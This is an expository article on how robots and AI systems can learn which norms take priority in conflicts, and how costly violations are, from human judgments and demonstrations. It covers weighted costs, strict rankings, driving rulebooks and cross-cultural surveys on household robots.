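# Learning norm priorities and violation costs from human judgments and demonstrations

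## What has to be learned when norms conflict

Norm learning is a field of artificial intelligence research that studies how a machine can learn a community's rules of conduct from people rather than from a programmer's list. Part of the field deals with conflicting rules. A machine that cannot follow all its rules at once needs to know which violation is worse and, often, how much worse. Researchers try to infer this from what people say about these conflicts and how they act in them.

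A household robot that detects a fire while its owner is in the bathroom can barge in, or it can knock and wait for an answer. Barging in gets help to the owner sooner but intrudes on someone who may be undressed. Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots’ Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, presented this dilemma to 301 people in the United States and 435 in China, with either a fire or a burst pipe as the emergency. Respondents rated both actions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Across the two emergencies, American respondents gave barging in an average of 5.35 and knocking 4.32, while Chinese respondents slightly preferred knocking, at 4.79 to 4.56. Support for barging in was stronger when the emergency was a fire.

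A *norm* is a requirement, prohibition or permission that a community expects its members, or its machines, to respect. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) adds that enough people must follow the instruction and enough must demand that others follow it. Putting milk in coffee is common, but people don't demand it of each other, so it is only a widespread preference. Queuing for coffee is a norm because people do demand it. Demands vary in strength, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and in preliminary research Malle and colleagues found that people largely agree on how to rank such phrases.

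In the bathroom case, one norm is to protect people from danger without delay, and another is not to walk in on someone in private. A *norm conflict* is a situation in which every available course of action violates at least one norm. The bathroom case is a conflict only as long as the robot has just those two actions. If it also had a loudspeaker that could be heard through the door, there might be no conflict.

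*Priority* is the standing of one norm over another when the robot cannot keep both. *Violation cost* is a number for how bad a course of action is by the norms. Each norm has a *weight*, which multiplies the amount by which the action breaks that norm, and the cost is the sum of the results. Suppose safety has weight 10 and privacy weight 2, and each action breaks its norm for one moment. Barging in costs 2 and knocking costs 10, so the robot should barge in. Now suppose that nine alarms in ten are false. Knocking endangers the owner only one time in ten, its expected cost falls to 1, and the robot should knock. Raise the weight of safety to 30 and the expected cost of knocking becomes 3, which makes barging in the better choice again. Safety has the higher weight in all three cases, so knowing the order of the two norms would not have settled what to do. (A strict ranking, in which a lower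 norm counts only when the options tie on every higher one, would send the robot through the door at any chance of fire whatever.)

### Why learn priorities instead of writing them in

Designers can choose the weights themselves, and some do. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) describes a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms and hand-set weights: 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for not getting damaged, and 40,000 for not letting a human come to harm. In one test the robot finds broken glass that would damage it. A human walks into the room with probability 0.125 at each step, so ignoring the glass for a single step has an expected violation cost of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up has a violation cost of 200, so the robot vacuums it up. That is sensible behaviour, but any human-safety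 weight above 1,592 would have led to the same choice. The test therefore gives little support for 40,000 in particular, and the exact weight could matter a good deal in another conflict.

Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, gives two reasons for having machines learn norms: people may have too many of them to program in advance, and norms vary between cultures and over time.

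The evidence for the first reason is good. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named belonged to only one scene. Li and colleagues wrote up to eight versions of each of their 15 scenarios, changing details such as who was present or how bad the consequences would be, and these changes shifted the ratings in most scenarios. Their ten household norms form 45 pairs, so a designer who wanted a priority for every pair in a hundred contexts would have to set 4,500 priorities.

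Cultural differences are harder to interpret. One of the widest gaps Li and colleagues report between American and Chinese respondents concerns a dinner guest who may be allergic to a dish. Americans rated "take no action" at 1.66, while Chinese respondents rated it at 4.21. But the Americans were about ten years older on average, and Li and colleagues suggest that food allergies are less common, and less of a worry, in Asian countries. If so, the two groups may have disagreed about how dangerous the dish was rather than about how safety ranks against table manners.

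In a much larger survey, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) had 25,422 people in 90 societies rate how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as singing or arguing, are in ten situations, such as a funeral or a bus. People everywhere largely agreed on what might be wrong with a given behaviour, such as that it was vulgar or inconsiderate. Societies differed in how heavily each fault counted, and weights can express that difference. Yet norms varied far more between situations than between societies. Changes over time were also small. Of twelve behaviours that an earlier team had asked about some twenty years before, crying changed most, with its rating rising by 0.56 on a six-point scale on average across 22 societies, while the rating for flirting fell by 0.34. The shifts were consistent across countries, but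 a robot following the norms of twenty years ago would still mostly behave acceptably. The case for learning therefore rests mainly on the number of situations, and less on differences between cultures or changes over time. Norms about robots are newer, however, and may change faster.

Learning priorities also matters for a practical reason, because a machine will have some even if its makers never chose them. Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *RobotValues*, tested ten vision-language models, which roboticists use to plan a robot's actions from images and text. The test covers 8,707 household scenes in which each possible action serves a different value. By default, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and to neglect privacy. When told to prioritise a value that went against their defaults, they picked a fitting action in only 13% to 25% of cases, and random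 picking would have scored about 20%. Most of these models are small (2 to 8 billion parameters), so larger ones may follow such instructions better. Language models also wrote the scenes and the reactions of the people in them, so the results describe how the models behave rather than what real householders want. Han and colleagues also trained one model further on such scenes, naming the value to favour each time, and its score when the instruction went against its default rose from 18% to 78%. Even with this training, someone still has to find out which priority to state in the prompt.

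Malle and colleagues recommend that designers build a starting set of legal, moral and social norms into the machine, which then updates them through instruction, observation and feedback.

### States, actions and imperfect choices

Most methods for learning priorities describe behaviour with a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of acting step by step. An MDP has states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and usually rewards. In the bathroom case, a state would include where the robot is, whether the door is open and how far the fire has spread. The robot could knock, wait or enter, and the probabilities would include the chance that the fire spreads before the next step. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, or assigns each action a probability. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions.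 A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory from a person or other agent that a researcher uses as evidence of what that agent values.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and searches for a good policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts with observed behaviour and infers the rewards that would make it sensible. If a carer always knocks except when there is smoke, a reward for privacy and a larger one for safety would explain the pattern. Malle and colleagues doubt that IRL is enough for learning norms. Without further information, an IRL algorithm cannot separate conduct that benefits the person from conduct that benefits the community. It also produces no explicit norms, so it cannot detect conflicts between them. Kasenberg and Scheutz offer one remedy in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, which is to write the norms down and learn only their weights from behaviour.

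People also make mistakes, or waver, so any method that learns from them needs a model of error. The usual one is the *logistic choice rule*: people choose the better of two options with a probability that rises smoothly with its advantage. For two actions $a$ and $b$ with violation costs $C(a)$ and $C(b)$, the rule is

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(C(b) - C(a))}}$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ measures how consistently people pick the less costly action. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always pick the less costly one. With $\beta = 1$, they pick it 73% of the time when its cost is lower by 1, and 95% of the time when its cost is lower by 3. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives the same formula with rewards in place of costs, for language models that learn from people's comparisons of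 two answers. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), this rule is the Bradley-Terry model when there are two options and the multinomial logit model when there is a larger discrete set. Roboticists often call it Boltzmann rationality.

In the formula, $\beta$ only multiplies differences in costs, so doubling every cost and halving $\beta$ leaves each probability unchanged. Choices alone can therefore show at best how costs compare, not their absolute size. This is harmless when all the evidence is of one kind, but it becomes a problem when a learner combines, say, careful questionnaire answers with hurried demonstrations, because the two need different values of $\beta$. Setting $\beta$ too high makes a learner treat people's slips as deliberate, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting it too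 high is especially damaging.

The rule's other feature, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists among its properties, is that the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. Suppose knocking and barging in have the same violation cost, so each gets half the choices. If we add a third option with the same cost, barging in while shouting a warning, the rule predicts that knocking will fall from a half to a third. But people who preferred to knock have no reason to change their minds, so one would expect the two ways of barging in to split the other half. How finely a researcher divides up the options can therefore bias the learned weights.

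### Measuring how badly an action breaks a norm

The costs so far have relied on a loose phrase, "the amount by which the action breaks that norm". Kasenberg and Scheutz make it exact. They write each norm in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events that uses operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". They then take a trajectory and look for the smallest set of time steps that one would have to strike out for the rest to satisfy the norm. The size of that set, times the norm's weight, is the cost for that norm, and the violation cost of the whole trajectory is the sum over norms. Leaving out discounting for the moment,

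$$\text{Viol}(\tau) = \sum_i w_i \cdot \min\{\,|J| : \tau \setminus J \text{ satisfies norm } i\,\}$$

where $\tau$ is the trajectory, $J$ is a set of time steps, $\tau \setminus J$ is what remains without them, and $w_i$ is the weight of norm $i$.

Suppose a quiet-hours norm of weight 2 forbids vacuuming at night, and the robot does so for three steps. Removing those three steps would leave only behaviour that complies with the norm, so the violation cost is 3 × 2 = 6. If the hall was also dirty for four steps, and cleanliness has weight 1, the total cost is 10. Staying quiet and leaving the hall dirty for seven steps would have had a cost of 7, so by these weights the robot should have waited until morning. When outcomes depend on chance, the robot minimises the expected cost.

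The word "smallest" in the definition can have odd effects. Suppose the norm is "once the owner has said stop, never speak again", and a robot speaks three times after the owner says it. Removing the three steps at which the robot spoke would satisfy the norm, but so would removing the single step at which the owner said stop, since the remaining trajectory would contain no order to disobey. The violation cost is therefore that of one step, however often the robot speaks. This shows that a norm's cost depends on its wording as well as its weight. A designer can avoid the problem by writing the norm in terms of a lasting state, such as a silent mode that stays on.

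Kasenberg and Scheutz also discount later violations, multiplying the cost of a violation at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma = 0.99$ in their tests. They do this because their trajectories never end, and a norm that the robot broke forever would otherwise have infinite cost. Discounting is hard to defend morally. Breaking the quiet-hours norm at the first three steps has a cost of 5.94, while the same violation a hundred steps later has a cost of 2.17, even though the neighbours lose the same amount of sleep.

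The choice of $\gamma$ can even decide what the robot does. In another of their tests, there is again glass on the floor, and the human is on the phone. The robot can interrupt with a warning and then leave the glass. The interruption costs 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, because the call is still going on with probability 0.8 when the robot arrives, and a floor that stays dirty forever costs 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than the 200 for vacuuming up the glass, so the robot gives the warning. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the dirty floor would cost 1,000, and the robot should damage itself to clean it up, even though the norms and their weights are the same. Kasenberg and Scheutz call the validity of discounting debatable, but they also see faults in the alternatives. Planning over a fixed number of steps is similarly short-sighted, and averaging the cost over an endless future makes any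 temporary violation count for nothing. A task with a definite end, like one night's cleaning, needs no discounting.

The time and memory their method needs also grow exponentially with the number of norms, so it suits a handful of norms better than the large collections that make learning attractive.

### Where the weights could come from

To learn how much weight people give to different norms, researchers can ask them to rate each action or norm separately, as Li and colleagues did. They can also make people choose between two wrongs. Eriksson and colleagues, for example, asked whether it is right to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin when one of the two is unavoidable. Researchers can collect verdicts on particular cases, such as whether a robot that barged in acted acceptably, or they can watch what people do. But Malle and colleagues point out that someone who obeys a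 prohibition usually gives an observer nothing to see. An observer therefore learns more about how much weight a carer gives to privacy when the carer breaks in at the smell of smoke than when the carer knocks as usual.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, model many kinds of feedback as approximately rational choices from a set of options, using the general form of the logistic rule. A researcher who writes a questionnaire knows the options, but nobody wrote down those open to the carer at the bathroom door. They may have included shouting or fetching someone else, and a learner that guesses the set wrongly may infer the wrong weights from a sensible act.

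## Strict rankings, weights and partial orders

A learned priority can take three forms. In a *strict ranking*, also called lexicographic, a lower norm matters only when the options tie on every higher one. With *weights*, enough small violations can outweigh a large one. A *partial order* ranks some pairs of norms and leaves others unranked.

Suppose knocking on the bathroom door leaves a 1-in-20 chance that the owner comes to harm, while barging in removes the danger but breaks the privacy norm once. If safety ranks strictly above privacy, the robot should barge in, because knocking is less safe and privacy matters only when choosing between equally safe actions. With weights of 10 for safety and 1 for privacy, knocking has an expected cost of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and barging in has a cost of 1, so the robot should knock. A partial order that leaves safety and privacy unranked permits either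 action. It still rules out barging in and then lingering in the doorway, which is worse for privacy than barging in alone and no better for safety.

### When weights can imitate a strict ranking

Suppose for a moment that there is no uncertainty: the owner either comes to harm or doesn't, and the robot knows which. Suppose also that no emergency lasts more than eight steps, so the robot can intrude for eight steps at most. Any safety weight more than eight times the privacy weight then gives the same choices as a strict ranking. In general, the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ of the higher and lower norm must satisfy

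$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} > \frac{B}{d}$$

where $B$ is the largest possible difference between two options on the lower norm, and $d$ is the smallest difference, other than zero, on the higher one. If the robot must also respect a 1-in-20 chance of harm, $d$ falls to 0.05 and the ratio has to exceed 160. The imitation fails if breaches of the lower norm can pile up without limit, or if differences on the higher norm can be as small as one likes.

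Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum-cleaning robot uses weights that act like a strict ranking in some cases but not in others. Discounting limits each norm's total to the equivalent of 100 violations, so the combined cost of violating the three lower norms can never exceed 100 × (1 + 5 + 200) = 20,600. One certain and immediate harm to a human has a cost of 40,000, so human safety effectively comes first. But a 50% chance of the same harm has an expected cost of 20,000, which the lower norms could in principle outweigh.

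With more than two norms, each weight has to exceed the sum of the weights below it. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, prove that this works for driving rules that a car either keeps or breaks. They make the reward for keeping each rule 2.01 times the reward for keeping the next one down, and add a small bounded term to separate trajectories that keep the same rules. For three rules the rewards are about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01, so keeping the top rule is worth more than keeping both of the others. The proof assumes that the planner knows how the scene will unfold. If the bounded term is ignored, a planner that maximised the expected value of this reward would accept a 49% chance of a collision rather than drive on the hard shoulder for certain.

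When the higher norm varies continuously, as a probability does, no formula can turn a strict ranking into a single score. Among options with a 5% chance of harm, one with no intrusion would have to score higher than one with a full intrusion, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The same is true at 5.1%, and the two gaps cannot overlap, because every option at 5.1% must score lower than every option at 5%. Each possible chance of harm therefore needs its own gap on the number line, and each gap contains a fraction. Mathematicians can list all the fractions one after another, but they cannot list all the numbers between 0 and 1, so there are too few fractions for every gap to contain a different one.

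A computer can represent only finitely many probabilities, so in principle a large enough ratio between weights would always reproduce a strict ranking. But Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lexicographic Descent* that, in practice, very unequal weights make the usual optimisation methods unstable. Their method starts with more equal weights and shrinks those on lower-ranked objectives during the search.

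*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) traces the difference between weights and strict rankings to one axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The continuity axiom requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If harm has a weight of 10 and walking in on someone has a weight of 1, a 1-in-10 chance of harm is exactly as bad as walking in on someone. Under a strict ranking, any chance of harm is worse. Hausner proved in 1954 that if we drop continuity and keep the theory's other axioms, preferences can be represented by lists of numbers compared from first to last. The 2025 paper adds an axiom called Safety First, which says that a gamble with any chance of the catastrophic outcome, however small, is worse than every gamble without it. Two numbers are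 then enough: the probability of staying safe and, where that is equal, the expected reward given safety.

### Learning a strict ranking from choices

The logistic choice rule compares options on a single score, so it cannot express a strict ranking. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, extend it to several. Their method, LORI, looks for reward functions $r_1, r_2, \dots$ in order of priority. For each one, it gives the probability that option $x$ is significantly better than option $y$:

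$$P(x \succ_i y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i\,(r_i(x) - r_i(y) - \varepsilon_i)}}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ measures consistency, as $\beta$ did before, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the threshold for a significant difference. When the difference equals the threshold, the probability is one half. Swapping $x$ and $y$ gives the probability that $x$ is significantly worse, and whatever probability remains, $P(x \equiv_i y)$, is that of no significant difference. The decision passes down the ranking only if every higher reward has failed to settle it:

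$$P(x \succ y) = \sum_{i} P(x \succ_i y) \prod_{j<i} P(x \equiv_j y)$$

Suppose safety is the first reward and privacy the second, with $\alpha = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 1$ for both, and barging in is better for safety by 0.5 and worse for privacy by 2. Safety favours barging in with probability 0.12, knocking with probability 0.002, and neither with probability 0.88. When safety favours neither, privacy nearly always favours knocking, so people knock about 87% of the time overall. If the safety advantage grows to 2, they barge in 98% of the time, and making barging in even worse for privacy would not lower that below 98%.

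LORI adjusts the rewards and thresholds to make the observed choices as probable as possible. It does not require the order to be specified beforehand, because it can fit any order.

However, a threshold can make preferences cyclic. Hüyük and colleagues give an example with three options whose scores on the first reward are −0.6, 0 and 0.6, and on the second 2, 0 and −2. With a threshold of 1, the first option tends to beat the second and the second tends to beat the third, because differences of 0.6 on the first reward are too small to count and the second reward decides. But the third tends to beat the first, because a difference of 1.2 is large enough. They use the cycle to show that no single reward could produce such choices. The cycle is also a problem for anyone building a machine on the learned priorities, because each option tends to lose to another.

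Hüyük and colleagues tested LORI on simulated cancer treatment, where the aim was to keep the average white blood cell count above a threshold and, subject to that, to shrink the tumour. From 1,000 comparisons, LORI learned to predict 92.4% of new ones, against 89.1% for a method that learns a single reward. A treatment policy based on LORI's rewards beat the simulated clinicians' own policy in 71.5% of comparisons, and one based on the single reward did so in 65.7%. This test favoured LORI because they had generated the comparisons with LORI's own formula. When they used a weighted sum instead, the two methods predicted about equally well (96.9% and 97.0%). LORI can therefore fit well even when preferences follow a weighted sum, so a good fit does not by itself show that people rank strictly.

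The other application used records of American liver transplants, covering 4,070 patients, 3,942 organs and about 2.45 million comparisons between a patient who received an organ and one who did not. Hüyük and colleagues estimated each patient's need, from how long the patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit, the extra days the patient would live with the organ. The single-reward method valued one day of need at a constant 1.6 or so days of benefit. LORI ranked need above benefit, with a threshold of 0.8944 and a weight of 0.0139 per day, so a difference in need becomes significant at about 64 days. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that no benefit can outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days.

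That overstates how strict the learned ranking is. At the threshold, need decides the choice only half the time, and by the formula above, a gap of 130 days decides it about 71% of the time. The records also reflect how livers are allocated. In the United States, a score of how sick each patient is determines who is offered a liver, and clinicians then decide whether to accept it, partly by how much good it would do. Need would therefore come first in such data whatever the clinicians thought about need and benefit.

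### Rulebooks for driving

Designers of self-driving cars have used partial orders. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the approach of the company nuTonomy. A *rulebook* is a set of rules, each with a measure of how badly a trajectory breaks it, and a priority order that may leave some pairs of rules unranked. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more, there is a higher-ranked rule that it breaks less. Even the top rule only ranks trajectories, so the car still has a least bad choice when every trajectory breaks that rule. If the rule were a hard constraint, a limit that may never be crossed, the car would have no permitted choice.

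In one example from Censi and colleagues, an obstacle partly blocks the lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or swing out over the lane boundary. Not getting stuck ranks highest, and the rulebook does not rank staying in lane against keeping clear of obstacles. Stopping is therefore the worst choice, and the other two are incomparable. A manufacturer can complete the order either way. If it ranks lane-keeping above clearance, the car squeezes past, and if it ranks clearance higher, the car swings out. Censi and colleagues want national regulation, after public debate, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, and would leave much of the rest to manufacturers. They estimate that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in a dozen ranked groups.

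Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, tested a rulebook against human judgment. Experts had ranked the rulebook's 14 rules without seeing the human judgments. Sixty-five experienced drivers watched pairs of simulated videos in which a car drove through the same scene in two ways, and picked the more reasonable one. The drivers compared 1,682 pairs from 92 scenes. Helou and colleagues also fitted several models to the drivers' choices, including logistic regression, which applies the logistic choice rule to a weighted sum of violations.

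The rulebook left 118 pairs unranked and matched the crowd's overall preference on 78.9% of the others. The learned weights matched it on 79.1% of all pairs, and a random forest, a more flexible model whose decisions are hard to explain, matched it 82.3% of the time. The rulebook, which was written without any data, did about as well as the weights fitted to the crowd and came close to the median participant, who agreed with the crowd 84.1% of the time.

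The rulebook matched most people's judgment in one scene but not in another. In the first, the car hits either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 people thought it more reasonable to hit the vehicle. The rulebook agreed, but the learned weights and the random forest both favoured hitting the pedestrian. In the second, the car either strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road or passes far too close to a vehicle on its right. All 14 people preferred the slight straying. The rulebook favoured passing too close, because it ranks driving on the correct side above keeping a safe distance, regardless of the size of the breach.

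Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, tested a newer rulebook, with rules in ranked groups, on the same videos and reached 80.9% agreement, or 81.8% after tuning the rules' thresholds. They attribute much of the remaining gap to disagreement among people, which explains only part of it. On pairs where more than nine in ten people agreed, Helou and colleagues' rulebook, with a small decision tree to settle the unranked pairs, was wrong 13% of the time and the learned weights 10%. Chang and colleagues also searched for the best order of the groups in each scene separately, keeping the most safety-critical rules on top. Agreement rose only to 86%, even though they fitted and scored the orders on the same comparisons.

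Some of the remaining errors may come from how the rules measure violations rather than from how the rules are ordered. When Chang and colleagues required only the centre of the car, not the whole car, to stay on the correct side of the road, 69 of the rulebook's preferences changed and agreement fell by two percentage points.

### Should moral norms have a strict order?

The moral case for a strict ranking is that some wrongs should never be accepted to avoid lesser ones, however many. With finite weights, enough trivial wrongs always outweigh a grave one. If an injury weighs ten times as much as an intrusion, eleven intrusions are worse than one injury, and raising the ratio only raises the number of intrusions required. Someone who thinks it is wrong to let one householder burn to spare others embarrassment, no matter how many, needs a strict ranking.

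In practice, a fixed order at the top also limits the damage when learned weights are wrong, as they were about the pedestrian. Censi and colleagues argue that a car can safely learn its lesser rules from local drivers, even from malicious data, as long as the safety rules rank above them. A strict ranking is also easier to explain, because one rule decides each comparison.

The main objection to strict rankings is that almost everything a machine does changes the chance of harm slightly, so if safety ranks strictly first, lower norms hardly ever affect its decisions. A household robot would enter the bathroom every few minutes, regardless of privacy, in case the owner had fallen, and a self-driving car would never leave the garage. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict rankings suit only goals that cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice.

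Rulebooks avoid this result because most of their rules have thresholds. A car that keeps more than the required distance from pedestrians has a violation of zero, whether by a centimetre or a metre, so options often tie and lower rules decide between them. Algorithms that learn strict rankings need something similar. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) treats actions as equal on the first goal when their estimated values differ by less than a small tolerance, because noisy estimates almost never tie exactly. Someone has to choose the threshold, and that choice determines how much risk is acceptable for the sake of lower norms. A strict ranking with thresholds therefore still involves trade-offs, and a learner has to find the thresholds as well as the order.

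A strict order can also magnify the effect of a doubtful judgment. Censi and colleagues simulated a car that could not avoid a crash. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and crashed at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that would be its fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there at a higher speed. Giving fault some weight is reasonable, but under this order no difference in speed, and so in injuries, could outweigh it.

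These objections apply much less to putting a few grave norms, with sensible thresholds, above all the others than to ranking every norm strictly. Methods that combine rankings with ties or weights make this possible. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) ranks classes of rules and gives rules in the same class equal priority, and Censi and colleagues let designers merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) learn weights from people's comparisons of driving behaviour while respecting a given priority order of traffic rules. In a pilot study with a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, their method captured preferences about as well as existing methods and did better on safety.

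## Asking people how strong norms are and which should yield

Researchers can ask people about a single norm or about a conflict between norms. A strength question covers one norm, such as "How firmly does your community demand that a robot knock before entering a bathroom?" A conflict question describes a situation in which norms clash, such as "If there is smoke in the hallway, should the robot knock or go straight in?" Researchers need fewer strength questions, because there are far fewer norms than pairs of norms, but a robot in that hallway needs the answer to the conflict question.

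### Rating norms one at a time

In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle (2020) tested whether English speakers agree on the strength of the usual phrases for stating norms. In the first of four online studies, 120 people ranked 23 terms, either from most to least prohibited or from most to least prescribed. An individual's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.76 on average for prohibitions and 0.60 for prescriptions, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In the second study, 393 people rated terms from 1 to 10, and the average ratings correlated with the earlier average ranks at 0.98. Terms that appeared in two lists alongside different words received nearly the same average rating in both.

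In the third study, 202 people imagined joining a new community and learning its norms from such phrases. Agreement was lower, at 0.68 for prohibitions and 0.57 for prescriptions. In the fourth, 190 people ranked and rated eight terms, and agreement rose to between 0.74 and 0.83. Malle then kept the terms that people distinguished most clearly. On a scale from 1 to 11, the prohibitions are "frowned upon" (4.25), "objectionable" (5.89), "unacceptable" (7.31), "barred" (9.47) and "forbidden" (10.58). The prescriptions are "suggested" (5.36), "encouraged" (6.31), "called for" (7.31), "expected" (8.87) and "required" (10.30).

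Two randomly chosen people agreed with each other less than one person agreed with the group, and the figure for pairs was 0.54 to 0.69 in the last study. Malle also excluded from the averages people whose answers ran against the group's, who were 3% to 15% of those rating prohibitions or prescriptions. Even so, the order of the words is well established. The studies do not measure the strength of any actual norm, since nobody rated an act such as walking in on someone in the bathroom. People who agree that "forbidden" is stronger than "frowned upon" may still disagree about which of the two applies to that act.

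The ratings are not weights that can be added up, either. If they were, three acts that people frown upon would total 3 × 4.25 = 12.75 and be worse than one forbidden act, at 10.58. A robot could then justify a forbidden act on the grounds that it avoided three frowned-upon ones. Replacing the ratings with 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 would keep the five prohibitions in the same order but make the forbidden act worse than the other three combined. Malle leaves open whether the steps on the scale are equal. Adding up violations requires more than equal steps, because a norm with twice the rating must also be twice as bad to break.

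### When the stronger norm should lose

When people rate norm A as stronger than norm B, we need further premises to conclude that A should take priority in a conflict between them. The ratings must hold in the situation where the conflict arises, not just in general. The two violations must be similar in size and likelihood, because a slight risk to safety may matter less than a gross intrusion. And the situation must not involve another norm that changes which of the two should take priority.

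The two ratings also have to be comparable, which is a problem when a prescription conflicts with a prohibition, as when protecting someone requires walking in on them. "Called for" and "unacceptable" both average 7.31 on Malle's scales, but two norms with these ratings would not necessarily balance, because different people rated the two phrases and answered different questions. One group rated how strongly a community wants a behaviour, and the other rated how strongly it tries to deter one.

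The inference fails in the following case. People rate going through a guest's bag as forbidden and helping guests as only encouraged. At dinner, one guest has a severe allergic reaction, and the only adrenaline pen in the house is in the bag of another guest, who has gone for a walk. The robot should open the bag, even though the norm against doing so has the higher rating.

The researcher seems to have asked about the wrong norm, since helping someone who may be dying is required and people would probably have rated that norm higher. But to ask about it, the researcher must first think of the emergency, and could then ask directly what the robot should do. Strength ratings are a reasonable first guess when the violations are alike and the ratings are far apart, but in most hard conflicts neither condition holds.

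### Asking about the conflict itself

Li and colleagues surveyed Americans and Chinese about conflicts between ten norms for a household robot: safety, privacy, consideration for feelings, data security, efficiency, social rules, the owner's commands, accommodating people's behaviour, honesty, and loyalty to the owner. Each of the 15 scenarios offered two or three possible actions, 39 in all, and they treated each action as representing one norm. Participants read every scenario and rated each action separately from 1 to 7.

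Each participant saw a randomly chosen version of each scenario, so differences in the ratings between versions show the effect of context. In the allergy case, the versions differed in whether the owner or the robot was serving the dish, whether the guests were friends or family, and whether the allergy was slight or severe. Li and colleagues recruited people through online platforms, paid them a dollar each, and discarded about a third of the responses as incomplete, rushed or inattentive. They published results for six of the scenarios, and the average ratings for five of these are below.

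| Scenario | Action and the norm it stands for | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency while the owner is in the bathroom | Barge in (safety) | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| | Knock first (privacy) | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| Someone asks about an outfit | Judge honestly (honesty) | 5.40 | 4.69 |
| | Be tactful (consideration) | 3.94 | 5.14 |
| Person walking on the wrong side of a hallway | Keep right (social rules) | 2.65 | 3.34 |
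| | Move aside (accommodation) | 5.61 | 4.64 |
| Guest may be allergic to a dish | Interrupt and tell everyone (safety) | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| | Do nothing (social rules) | 1.66 | 4.21 |
| Payment details missing for a grocery order | Ask the owner (data security) | 5.97 | 5.35 |
| | Look them up in past orders (efficiency) | 3.72 | 4.47 |

In the bathroom scenario, the severity of the emergency mattered more than the country. Whether the emergency was a fire or a burst pipe accounted for about 10% of the variation in ratings after other factors were set aside, while country accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings of barging in. The same two norms applied in both emergencies, so giving each norm a fixed strength could not have predicted the change in ratings.

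On the outfit question, Chinese respondents rated tact above honesty when the outfit belonged to a friend of the owner (5.63 to 4.20), but honesty above tact when it belonged to a stranger (5.61 to 4.47). The relationship made no significant difference to the Americans, who favoured honesty overall. The Chinese averages in the table combine both cases, so the slight lead they give tact does not describe either one well.

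Treating each action as one norm is a problem in two of the scenarios. In the hallway, the robot could move aside either to accommodate the person or to keep them safe. The movement is the same and satisfies both norms, so the ratings of these two options compare reasons for moving aside. Respondents in both countries preferred moving aside to keeping right, and they rated keeping right even lower when the other person was elderly or disabled.

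In the allergy scenario, both groups liked a third action best, quietly telling the owner. Li and colleagues count this as consideration for feelings, which would mean people ranked consideration above safety. But the owner can warn the guest, so people may have liked the action because it serves both norms. Li and colleagues varied the severity of the allergy but don't report separate ratings for slight and severe cases. They acknowledge that matching each action to one norm is a simplification.

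When people rate options separately, the option with the higher average can also differ from the one most people would choose. If one person rates barging in at 7 and knocking at 1, and two others each rate barging in at 4 and knocking at 5, barging in has the higher average (5 against 3.7) although two of the three prefer knocking. Some answers may also reflect what people would want as owners. In a sixth scenario, the robot has witnessed an accident for which its owner may be responsible. Americans rated "always tell the truth" at 4.70 when the owner was not responsible and at 3.99 when the owner was. Perhaps they think loyalty matters more when the owner is in trouble, but they may also prefer a robot that would not testify against them.

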